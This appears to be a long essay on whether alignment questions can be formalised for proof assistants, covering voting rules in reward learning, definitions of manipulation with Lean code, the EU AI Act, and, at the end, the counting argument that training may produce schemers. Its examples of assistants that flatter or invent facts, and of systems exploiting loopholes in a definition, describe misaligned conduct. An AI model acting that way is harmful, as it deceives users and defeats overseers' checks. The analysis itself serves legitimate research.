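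A proof assistant could confirm the formula with c left as a variable. But two courts that used these two ratios would treat a defendant with a 15% risk in opposite ways, without either making a mathematical error. Economists can measure part of c, such as hospital bills and lost wages. They cannot measure how much a victim's injury should count against the freedom of a person who would have harmed no one. Developers face a similar choice when they decide how readily a monitor should interrupt an AI agent.

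### Combining what different people want

Most chatbots learn partly from human comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices with a numerical score, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. When people disagree, the score has to combine their preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should deliberately choose how to combine them, with help from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions.

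The best-known result in that field is Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and imposed four conditions. The rule must work for every possible set of individual rankings. It must produce a complete ranking with no cycles. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must rank A above B. The group's ranking of A against B may depend only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow proved that every rule meeting all four conditions is a dictatorship, in which the group adopts one person's preferences no matter what the others want.

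Every acceptable rule therefore violates some condition, and different rules violate them in different ways. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. The letters could stand for three draft replies to a question about a controversial law:

| | 4 voters | 4 voters | 9 voters | 4 voters | 2 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
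| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

Three voting rules that treat the voters equally each pick a different reply. The Borda count gives a reply two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Majority preferences form a cycle: A over B, B over C, and C over A. Ranked pairs breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, A over B, so B wins.

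Developers use a voting rule when they train a reward model on human comparisons, even if they have never thought about voting rules. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that standard reward learning ranks responses by their Borda scores. The proof assumes unlimited comparison data and a reward model that can give each response any score. Borda tends to favour responses that most people find tolerable over responses that a narrow majority loves. Many developers first reduce the comparisons to majority verdicts, and the ranking then depends on how many head-to-head contests each response wins. In the example with 23 voters, that produces a three-way tie.

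Borda scores also depend on which other responses are in the comparison. With four options, the Borda count gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. If a light paraphrase of B is added to the example and every voter ranks it just below B, B now beats C by 47 points to 35, even though the voters still rank the original responses in the same order. Language models often produce near-copies, so Halpern and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness of current reward learning.

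Theorems like these rule out some combinations of properties and show what a developer gets with each rule, but the developer still has to choose the rule. According to Conitzer and colleagues, researchers who want to avoid dictators and vetoes have to weaken Arrow's last condition, that the ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A and B. Nearly everyone would agree with that choice because they dislike dictatorship, but the theorem is equally compatible with giving up the ban on dictators. Other choices are harder. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether experienced evaluators should count for more than others, which would violate the usual democratic standard, and who should speak for small children and animals.

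Some philosophers would object to aligning AI with people's combined preferences, whatever the voting rule. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the idea that AI should maximise these combined preferences as one of several theses that alignment researchers tend to assume. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target, and cite sociopaths and sadists as one reason. A theorem about voting rules can't help settle whether preferences are the right target, because it takes the voters and their rankings as given.

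### Defining the standard through reflection

ARC needs a scoring function in which somebody has already made all these choices. Winer calls it "something to align to" and specifies only that it should be a mathematically well-defined function from a model's outputs, or from states of the world, to scores for goodness. It could be far too slow to use in practice. He says ARC has spent very little time on it recently, and he considers it the most neglected part of the agenda. People have tried for a very long time to capture morality in a short list of precise rules, and he sees no sign that anyone has succeeded.

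According to Winer, the best current plans rely partly on deferring to people's future selves and partly on deferring to a model's guess about what an idealized future self would say. Philosophers call deference to an idealized self indirect normativity, and it is the strongest reply to the claim that normative questions can't be stated formally. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a formula in which the utility of a world is how good I would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. This requires someone to define the process, but not to know the right standard in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies the idea to all of humanity. An AI would pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, to the extent that their wishes then agreed.

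Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define a goal for an AI with full precision. He thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

The research organisation Orthogonal has a more recent version called QACI, for question-answer counterfactual interval. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, write out most of the mathematics. In outline, it works like this:

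1. A person works at a computer that holds a file with a question in it, and some time later the person saves an answer.
2. The definition ranges over possible universes that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simple ones. In each, it looks for programs that can find the question file and replace it with another file of the same length.
3. It replaces the question and follows that altered universe forward to find the answer the person would have given.
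4. It reads the answer as a piece of mathematics, which should be a function that scores the AI's possible actions.
5. It combines the scoring functions from all the universes and file locations, and the AI looks for an action with a high score.

Nobody could carry out this computation, so the AI is supposed to make educated guesses about its result, as mathematicians do about unproved statements. The definition is mostly formal, though a few parts are still placeholders. A completed version would make "this action scores higher than that one" a mathematical statement.

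The replacement question in step 3 contains a norm. Leake and Persson suggest the text "return a good scoring of actions". The word "good" enters the definition only as a string of letters, and the person who reads it has to decide what it means. Step 5 contains another norm. Leake and Persson could combine the scoring functions by averaging or bargaining, and they haven't chosen between the two. The definition was meant to solve the problem of combining preferences, but this choice raises the same problem again.

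Critics object that someone must also choose the person, the time allowed and the conditions for reflection. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, makes this argument against a related proposal to align AI with principles that emerge from a fair process. He finds that proposal more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but thinks it replaces the problem of finding the right values with that of defining a fair process. Russell's theorem sharpens the objection. "This person would return scoring function f" is a descriptive statement, however complicated. Concluding that an AI ought to follow f requires the premise that it ought to do whatever the process recommends, and anyone who dislikes f can reject that premise.

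Some people would have good reasons to reject a process that makes them reflect on their moral views. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, worries about people whose social surroundings make them want to protect those views from further reflection. Making them reflect anyway assumes that they should. Reflection may also go so far that it is no longer clear whose wishes it reveals. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and whose council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. The council decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. An ant that could understand the offer would be so unlike a real ant that Conitzer doubts whether the question is meaningful.

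Defenders have several answers. One defender, in the comments on *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, accepts that QACI hands power to the person who answers the question, because it was intended to put that person's values into effect. This is candid, but it gives everyone else no reason to agree. Christiano's low bar is more persuasive, because people who could never agree on the best process might well agree that a particular one would avoid disaster, and that could be enough for a first powerful AI.

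Another answer is that most sensible processes would reach similar conclusions, so the choice between them hardly matters. If true, this would help a great deal, because it would replace much of the normative dispute with a question of fact. But nobody can run any of these processes to check, and the people who expect convergence mostly have in mind processes they already consider sensible.

Indirect normativity reduces a huge number of normative choices, one for every situation an AI might face, to a few choices about a procedure, and people with different values often find it easier to agree on a procedure. It also exposes technical problems that researchers can work on. Winer's example is an AI that should make the world better by the user's eventual judgement, without influencing the user into judging the world favourably. He regards distinguishing improvement of the world from influence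 on the user as a real technical problem. A theorem about it would be worth having even if nobody ever agreed on the right process of reflection.

### Moral realism

The barrier between "is" and "ought" does not imply that normative questions lack answers. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and the barrier gives them no reason to change their minds. Pigden points out that Russell proves similar barriers for other subjects. For example, facts about the past and present do not entail substantive claims about the future, but this does not show that claims about the future are neither true nor false. Many realists also think that natural facts determine the moral facts. Pigden sees no conflict between this view and the barrier, because the principle connecting the two kinds of fact would not be a truth of logic, even if it were necessarily true.

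A realist who wanted to use a theorem prover would have to add moral premises as axioms and defend them in some other way. *in defense of the gap*, an essay on Russell's theorem, suggests that realists are left with inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the moral principles that make the most sense of everything else we have reason to believe. Accepting axioms this way need not be arbitrary, since Lean's users also have reasons for accepting the axiom of choice without a proof. But almost all of Lean's users accept the same three axioms, so a proof that uses only those convinces nearly all of them. A proof from a moral axiom convinces only the people who already held it, and is useful to others mainly for finding out what accepting it would commit them to.

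Conitzer thinks that whether moral realism is true matters a great deal for aligning an AI much more intelligent than people. If there are moral facts, such an AI would probably be better than humans at finding them, and people might feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. If there are none for it to find, its builders will have a harder time avoiding mistakes in specifying its goals. He suggests that the problem may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that a really good solution would require solving every other problem in philosophy. He also asks what people would do if the right thing turned out to be to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. Someone could accept that answer as correct and still refuse to build an AI that would act on it.

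## Questions whose key concept has no fixed boundary

A conjecture that a system never manipulates its users needs a definition of manipulation that decides every case, and the ordinary meaning of the word does not. Suppose a video service recommends whatever keeps people watching. Over a year, its suggestions turn a man who liked gardening videos into one who prefers angry political clips, because people who watch those clips come back more often. Nobody at the company planned this. Two of his friends know all these facts and share the same values, but one thinks the service manipulated him, while the other thinks manipulation requires someone who intends it. No further fact about the service would settle their disagreement, because English speakers have never had to agree on such a case.

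### Cats, gold and vehicles in the park

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain that a predicate has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor any fact about the world determines whether the predicate applies. Waismann imagined a cat next door that later grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead. People would not know whether to call it a cat. The same could happen with "gold", which seems to have an exact definition, if a substance passed every chemical test for gold but also emitted a new kind of radiation. Waismann agreed that such things do not happen, but replied that they might.

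The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but whoever wrote it may never have thought about roller skates or a toy car, and the word "vehicle" gives a judge little help in deciding whether they are banned. Waismann's examples are extravagant, as Zeifert remarks in *Rethinking Hart*, whereas Hart's could come up in ordinary life.

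Vagueness and ambiguity are easier to deal with than open texture. A vague word like "tall" has borderline cases along a known scale, so a cut-off removes them, such as the 1.835 metres Shapiro and Roberts suggest for a man. An ambiguous word like "bank" has two settled meanings, and the speaker only has to say which one they mean. With open texture, nobody knows beforehand where the doubtful cases will come from. "Mother" caused little trouble until technology allowed one woman to produce the egg and another to carry the child. Once that had happened, people easily coined terms such as "gestational mother". Someone writing a formal definition has to decide such cases before they arise.

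### Four definitions of manipulation

Soares and colleagues had trouble with "manipulate" in their work on shutdown, and later researchers have not agreed on a definition either. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed the attempts. Here are four candidates, where A influences B:

1. *Hidden influence.* A changes what B believes, wants or does, and B is unaware of how A is trying to do it.
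2. *Bypassed reasoning.* A changes what B believes, wants or does by some route other than giving B reasons to weigh.
3. *The disclosure test.* A changes B's decision, but would have failed if B had known what A was doing and why.
4. *The four-part definition.* A has an incentive to change B, intends to do so, acts covertly and harms B.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes the view that manipulation is hidden influence as the most influential in the field. The best-known version, by Susser and colleagues, also requires the manipulator to intend the influence and exploit a weakness in the target's decision-making. Kenton and colleagues include bypassed reasoning in their definition for language agents. Carroll and colleagues identify four ways definitions differ: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Requiring all four gives a strict definition, which Carroll and colleagues do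 not endorse.

Incentive is the easiest of the four to define exactly. The definition uses a graph with nodes for the system's decisions, facts about the user and the system's reward, and an arrow wherever one affects another. The system has an incentive to control a fact X if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions through X to its reward. For the video service, today's suggestions affect the man's tastes, and his tastes affect how much he watches tomorrow. A computer can quickly check for such a path. But Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often unclear which graph is correct, and that a system may not act on an incentive it has.

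Intent is harder. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends an effect if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the effect serves some objective, but they report no consensus on how to test for this. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists the designers, the product and the user as other places to look for an intention. It also considers asking only whether somebody could have foreseen the effect. A chatbot whose designers meant well could be manipulative by some of these standards but not others.

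The disclosure test fits into a short Lean definition:

```
def Manipulates {Msg Sit Dec : Type}
    (choice : Msg → Bool → Sit → Dec)
    (base a : Msg) (s : Sit) : Prop :=
  choice a false s ≠ choice base false s ∧
  choice a true s = choice base false s
```

Here `choice a false s` is the decision a person makes in situation s after receiving message a, and `choice a true s` is the decision they would make if they also received a full account of the message and its purpose. The message `base` is a neutral message for comparison. The definition holds when the message changes the decision and disclosure would change it back. Suppose a woman would normally leave her savings in the bank, but invests them after an assistant tells her that only three places remain in a fund. The message meets the definition if she would have left the money there had she known that the assistant invented the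 shortage.

The formula is exact, but most of the difficulty is now in its inputs. Nobody has the function `choice` for a real person. Somebody also has to pick `base`, and Carroll and colleagues show how hard that is for a recommender. The recommender's absence could mean random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's service, or no service at all, and a user's tastes would develop differently in each case.

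### Five cases

A definition should at least agree with ordinary judgement where ordinary judgement is clear. Consider five cases:

- A colleague gives you evidence that you should take a job, and tells you that she hopes you will.
- A friend persuades you to see a doctor about your cough. He asks after a good dinner, in a tone that always works on you, and you notice neither the timing nor the tone.
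- A photograph of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet frightens a smoker into quitting. She already knew the risks.
- The video service changes a man's tastes without anyone intending it, and without any planning by the system.
- An assistant praises a weak business plan because its training rewarded praise. The user knows that assistants flatter people, enjoys it anyway and invests her savings.

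The second column below gives the verdict that most English speakers would probably reach. Readers may dispute some of these verdicts.

| Case | Ordinary verdict | Hidden influence | Bypassed reasoning | Disclosure test | Four-part definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open argument | No | No | No | No | No |
| Persuasive friend | No | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | No | No |
| Frightening warning | No | No | Yes (wrong) | No | No |
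| Recommender | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether he would stop watching | No |
| Flattering assistant | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes | No (wrong) | No (wrong) |

Defining manipulation as bypassed reasoning is too broad, since it condemns every appeal to affection or fear. The other definitions miss the flattering assistant because its user knows what is going on. Guilt trips cause the same problem, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* uses them as the classic objection to tying manipulation closely to secrecy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that someone who is aware of an influence and does not assent to it is being coerced. That is hard to reconcile with the definition of coercion they cite elsewhere, in which the coercer leaves the victim only one acceptable option, because a person being guilt-tripped usually has several.

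Changing the conditions tends to produce new errors. Without the requirement of intent, the four-part definition could cover the recommender. But Carroll and colleagues point out that it would then also cover a system that did something covert and harmful once, by accident, while trying out actions at random. Even the open argument becomes difficult to classify after a small change, since someone who wants to keep you off a plane can truthfully tell you about recent crashes.

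The errors over the friend, the warning and the flattery are ordinary counterexamples, which a better definition might avoid. The recommender is a case of open texture, because there is no settled verdict for a definition to match. Labellers could help to distinguish the two kinds of case. If people who read the same full description agree about the friend but disagree about the recommender, their disagreement shows where the word's meaning is unsettled. Even high agreement would not show how the word applies to techniques the labellers had never seen.

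### How the European Union bans it anyway

European lawmakers banned some manipulation by AI without first settling what counts as manipulation. The ban, in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold. Somebody must sell, supply or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must aim at, or result in, a material distortion of people's behaviour. Behaviour is materially distorted when the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to decide differently. Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely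 to cause it.

The Act does not define "purposefully manipulative". Under the guidelines, the term covers techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy and free choice. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. A system may learn to manipulate from its training data, for which the guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues, or from training on human approval. However, the ban does not apply if the behaviour is "merely incidental" and the provider took suitable precautions against significant harm.

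The ban also protects people who notice an attempt to influence them but cannot resist it, so it could apply to the flattering assistant, which three of the four definitions do not cover. The frightening warning would probably be lawful even if an AI produced it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a system that appeals to emotions is not banned if it is transparent and gives accurate information. Whether the ban applied to the video service would depend on how much harm the service did and what precautions the company took.

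Words such as "appreciably" and "significant" have no exact boundary. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) gives examples (a bruise is normally too minor to count, but a fatal injury is not) and otherwise calls for case-by-case assessment. The guidelines do not bind the courts and leave authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. Lawmakers can use open-textured words because courts will decide new cases as they arise, but a definition given to a proof assistant must settle every possible case in advance.

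### How "computable" got a definition

Mathematicians have sometimes replaced an informal concept with an exact one so successfully that hardly anyone now uses the old one. Computability is the best example. In the early 1930s, mathematicians could recognise a method of calculation but had no definition of one. They could still show that a function was computable by writing down a method, but to show that no method existed, they needed a definition broad enough to cover every possible method. Manipulation has the same asymmetry. One example that everyone accepts is enough to show that an assistant manipulates people, but showing that it never does requires a definition that covers every message it could send.

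In 1936 Alan Turing analysed what a human clerk does when calculating on squared paper. The clerk can distinguish only finitely many symbols, be in only finitely many states of mind, and see only a limited number of squares at once. At each step the clerk changes a little of what is on the paper and moves a short distance. Turing argued that a simple abstract machine could imitate anything such a clerk does, and used the machine to prove that no method can decide whether an arbitrary statement of logic is provable. Alonzo Church had proposed a very different definition of what can be calculated, but the two definitions turned out to cover the same functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the thesis that these definitions are correct lets people replace "there is an effective method for this function" with a formal claim.

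A good replacement definition need not explain what the old word meant. Rescorla (2016), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts that the definitions of computability pick out the right functions, but denies that Turing's work analyses the concept. Turing's machines operate on symbols, so a rule is needed for which symbols stand for which numbers. Rescorla argues that the permitted rules must themselves be computable, which makes the analysis circular. A definition of manipulation could have a similar flaw and still support a theorem, provided it classifies cases correctly.

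Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, argues that "computable" had open texture, rather than an exact meaning that only needed to be written down. Early critics of the Church–Turing thesis objected that some officially computable functions would take too long to calculate. Computing the Ackermann function, for example, would need more particles than the universe contains, even for inputs as small as (5, 5). Earlier usage of "computable" did not settle whether such limits mattered.

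Another question was whether a function that lacks a value for some inputs can be computable. One such function gives the number of steps a computer program runs before it stops, and has no value if the program never stops. By the modern definition it is computable, because we can run the program and count the steps, even though the count goes on forever if the program doesn't stop. The logicians Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley argue that a proper method must also report when there is no value. By that standard the function is not computable, because such a method would decide whether any given program stops, which Turing's work shows is impossible. Shapiro thinks that the usage of the 1930s fitted both standards, and that mathematicians kept the modern one because it led to a rich theory.

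He describes a similar history for "polyhedron". Leonhard Euler found that the number of a polyhedron's corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, equals 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But for a cube with a cube-shaped cavity, it is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Some mathematicians responded that this was not a polyhedron, some restricted the theorem to simpler shapes, and others looked for a more general formula. Nobody had needed to decide what counted as a polyhedron until a theorem depended on it. Lean could have checked the proof that each definition allowed, but it would have been little help in choosing a definition.

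### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Sometimes it is possible to do better than agree on a definition. In a 1967 paper, which *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) treats as the classic source, Georg Kreisel showed how a theorem can settle the boundary of an informal concept. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, sets out the method. Take an informal concept I, and find two exact concepts, S and N, for which these three statements hold:

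1. Everything that is S is I.
2. Everything that is I is N.
3. Everything that is N is S.

The first two statements place I between S and N. Together with the third, which has to be a theorem, they imply that all three concepts cover exactly the same things.

Kreisel's own example was logical validity, the informal idea that an argument in a standard formal language is valid because of its form. Any argument with a proof in a standard system of rules is valid, because the rules are plainly sound. A valid argument plainly has no counterexample in the natural numbers, meaning no way of reinterpreting its terms as being about natural numbers that makes its premises true and its conclusion false. The completeness theorem of logic implies that every argument without such a counterexample has a proof. The valid arguments are therefore exactly the provable ones, so the informal idea has an exact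 boundary even though nobody stipulated one.

Smith stresses that the argument does not work on untrained intuition. Untrained people have no settled view on whether "the cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is valid, or whether a contradiction implies everything. Someone first has to make the concept more precise by choosing among reasonable options, and the argument applies only to the more precise concept. Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, adds that the statements linking I to S and N are not mathematical, because I has no mathematical definition. Smith would disagree that nobody can prove anything about an informal concept, and he has examples to support him. But Chow's point still holds for proof assistants, which can check the third statement, while people have to be convinced of the other two.

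For manipulation, S can be lies that a system tells to get somebody to make a harmful decision. Carroll and colleagues regard deception as a special case of manipulation, and few people would object to calling these lies manipulative. N can be any effect on what a person believes, wants or does, since manipulating a person requires having one. The first two statements look safe, but the third is false, because a cookery lesson has an effect on people and contains no lies. The difficult cases, including the friend, the frightening photograph and the video service, fall between S and N. Smith makes the same point about "tall", which does not become more exact when it is bounded by "over five foot" and "over seven foot".

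### Differential privacy

Privacy lies somewhere between computability and manipulation. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed an exact definition for people who publish statistics from personal data. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and every set S of possible results,

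Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Under ε-differential privacy, no single record can change the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε. An old survey method for embarrassing questions meets this definition. Each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People whose true answer is "yes" therefore say "yes" with probability 3/4, compared with 1/4 for everyone else. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Nobody can be sure whether an individual's answer is true, but the researchers can still estimate the overall share, because if a fraction p would truthfully answer "yes", they should expect a fraction 1/4 + p/2 to say "yes".

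The definition has been fruitful partly because its guarantees combine. If one release has ε = 0.5 and another has ε = 0.3, together they have at most ε = 0.8. The guarantee also holds whatever else a snooper knows, a strength it shares with good cryptographic definitions.

The formal definition of differential privacy leaves part of the informal question about privacy unanswered. Somebody has to choose the parameter ε. At ε = 0.1, one record can change the probability of an outcome by about 10%. At ε = 10, it can change one by a factor of about 22,000, and the procedure still satisfies the definition. The definition also doesn't cover what a study reveals about people in general. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may charge a smoker more whether or not the smoker took part. Some people would call that a loss of privacy, but under the definition it isn't one. Specialists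 know about these gaps and can explain them to anyone who relies on a theorem.

The definition compares a world that contains your record with one that doesn't, and both are easy to describe. The disclosure test makes a similar comparison, but it is less obvious how to describe its neutral message.

### Changing the subject

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used "explication" to mean replacing an inexact concept with an exact one. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he gave four tests for the new concept. It should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases. It should have exact rules of use. It should be fruitful, which for an empirical concept means supporting general laws and for a mathematical one means supporting theorems. And it should be as simple as the other tests allow. Greater fruitfulness can justify less similarity. For example, zoologists stopped counting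 whales as fish because excluding them let zoologists say much more about fish.

Differential privacy does well on these tests. The disclosure test for manipulation is exact and simple, but it does not count the flattering assistant as manipulative, and so far it has no body of theorems to make up for that. Nobody has yet offered a reason to exclude flattery from manipulation as good as the one zoologists had for no longer classifying whales as fish.

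P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication does not solve a philosophical problem about an ordinary concept, and that offering an exact scientific concept instead is only "to change the subject". He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, but that some jobs need a special tool.

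Both have a point, and which one matters more depends on who is asking. A researcher comparing two training methods may only need a measurable property related to manipulation, in which case Carnap's special tool is useful. A man who asks whether an assistant will manipulate his elderly mother is using the ordinary word, and a theorem about `choice` and `base` does not answer his question. The theorem might still reassure him if someone explained which kinds of pressure its definition omits.

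Shapiro's view of "computable" weakens Strawson's objection a little. He follows Waismann in thinking that, when a word has open texture, there is often no clear answer to whether a new definition preserves its old meaning. If ordinary usage never settled whether the word applies to the video service, a definition that settles it cannot be wrong about that case. But this defence covers only the cases that usage left open, so a definition that clears the flattering assistant still contradicts the ordinary use of the word.

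### Definitions under pressure

Carnap wanted a concept that would serve people who use it in good faith. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth asks for more than this. He wants a concept's "true name", by which he means a mathematical formulation that still captures what people meant even when a powerful system optimises for it. Most measures fail this test because the system finds ways to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

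Mutual information, one of Wentworth's examples, shows the difference. Suppose engineers want a signal Y to reveal nothing about a secret X, and they check that the correlation between the two is zero. If X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y = X², the correlation is zero, yet Y = 0 reveals that X = 0. A system that gained from leaking secrets could exploit this. Mutual information is zero only if X and Y are statistically independent, in which case Y reveals nothing about X.

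The disclosure test works badly under this kind of pressure. If a developer trains an assistant to sell investments and penalises every message that satisfies `Manipulates`, flattery and guilt go unpunished whenever they would work even on a user who knew about them. A less obvious problem is that the Lean definition counts a message as manipulation only if disclosure would restore the exact decision the person would have made after the neutral message. If learning that the shortage was invented would have made the woman with the savings angry enough to move her money to another bank, disclosure leads to a third decision, and the lie no longer counts as manipulation. Replacing the last line with `choice a true s ≠ choice a false s` fixes this problem but not the one with flattery.

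Open texture is more dangerous under optimisation than in ordinary life. People could use the word "gold" for centuries without meeting Waismann's radioactive substance. But a system that is rewarded for influencing people without meeting a definition of manipulation has an incentive to look for cases that the people who wrote the definition never imagined, and it can try many more messages than they did. A definition that correctly classifies every past example may therefore misclassify a large share of what such a system does.

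### What a conjecture about manipulation can establish

Proving a conjecture can establish something about an exact substitute for a vague concept. Given a model of how users respond, someone could try to prove that no message an assistant sends satisfies `Manipulates`. The result would be useful if the people relying on it knew how the definition treats flattery, although an assistant that only ever sent the neutral message would satisfy it trivially. Those people could also agree to treat some condition as sufficient for acceptable influence and make that agreement a premise of a conditional theorem.

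It can also establish something about every reasonable definition, using the two bounds from the squeezing argument. If an assistant sends even one message that is a lie of the kind in S, it manipulates people by every definition that includes S. A proof that an assistant never manipulates by any definition between S and N has to show that it never does anything in N, since N is itself one of those definitions. This means showing that the assistant has no effect on people at all. Carroll and colleagues explain that this requirement is usually too strict, because a system that chooses the order of maths exercises, for example, exists to change what students believe.

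The demand is more reasonable when it covers only a few chosen matters. A developer might try to prove that a maths tutor has no effect on how its students will vote or how much time they want to spend with it. A weaker theorem would show that the tutor has no incentive to change these things. This needs only a graph in which no path from the tutor's decisions to its reward passes through them, though the tutor could still change them by accident. Carroll and colleagues add that somebody has to decide which parts of a person's mind a system should leave alone, and that people will disagree about this for political reasons.

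No proof can establish that an assistant does not manipulate people in the ordinary sense of the word, because that sense does not determine whether some of the messages the assistant might send count as manipulation. Anyone who states such a conjecture could at least give the predicate a more modest name, such as `ReversedByDisclosure`. Readers who see `Manipulates` in a theorem may assume they already know the definition, but they would have to look up this one.

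## Questions that depend on systems not yet built

Even if everyone accepted a definition of manipulation, a proof that an assistant never manipulates people would need a particular assistant to be about. If the assistant exists, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) determine how it responds to every input, and a statement about it can be completely formal. In Lean:

```
def Never {In Out : Type} (net : In → Out)
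    (inputs : Set In) (bad : Set Out) : Prop :=
  ∀ x ∈ inputs, net x ∉ bad
```

Here `net` is the network's function written out in full, which for a large model means billions of numbers or more. If the model picks its words at random, the random numbers can be part of the input. The quantifier covers too many cases to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads), there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A proof would have to rely on some regularity in the weights that covers all of them. Finding one may be extremely hard, but the statement is fully defined once someone has chosen `inputs` and `bad`.

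For a model that a company plans to train next year, there is no `net`. It could be defined formally as the output of the training process if the code, the data and the source of randomness were all fixed, since together they would determine the weights before training began. The obvious way to learn anything about those weights would still be to train the model. In practice, developers have not fixed these things. They change the data halfway through, and some of the reward comes from human judgements that no code contains. A question about next year's model is therefore partly about what its developers will decide.

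### Proofs and physical machines

A proof about an existing network has limits too. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith described such limits for computer programs in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). He argued that verifying a program means showing that it agrees with a specification, and that the program and the specification both depend on somebody's model of the world. He recalled that in 1960 an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar was picking up reflections from the rising moon. The designers' model had left out the moon, so a proof that the program met its specification would not have revealed the problem.

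The philosopher James Fetzer applied a similar argument to the computer itself in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof can establish what an abstract program does, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show that the machine behaves as the proof assumes. Ten computer scientists wrote an angry letter to the journal, complaining that Fetzer had distorted the aims of verification. John Dobson and Brian Randell replied that specialists already knew about these limits, but that the public might overestimate what verification could do.

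Fetzer was right about the gap, but a similar gap exists between an engineer's calculations and the finished bridge, and engineers are still right to calculate. A proof about a program removes one source of error and helps people find the others. In a neural network, one place to look is the arithmetic. Chips round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, which is occasionally enough to change the word a model picks. The definition of `net` can include the rounding, and people can then test whether the chip follows it. The world outside the chip is much harder to describe, which is a problem for Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of proposals for proving an AI's actions safe in a mathematical model of the world.

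Both kinds of check need a system to compare with the model. Before the system exists, a mathematician can assume it will have some property, but nobody can test the assumption.

### Counting schemers

A much-debated question of this type is whether training will produce a schemer, a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith put the probability at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme. He examined a counting argument that training is more likely to produce a schemer than a model that wants what its trainers want, because more goals lead to scheming. A model that wants what its trainers want must have a fairly specific goal, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since doing well in training serves them all.

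Let F be the set of networks that would do well in training, and S the set of schemers among them. The argument's conclusion is that S makes up a large share of F. These sets are infinite, or so large that a plain count means little, so the argument needs a measure μ that gives every set of networks a weight. The share is then μ(S)/μ(F), which depends on the choice of μ.

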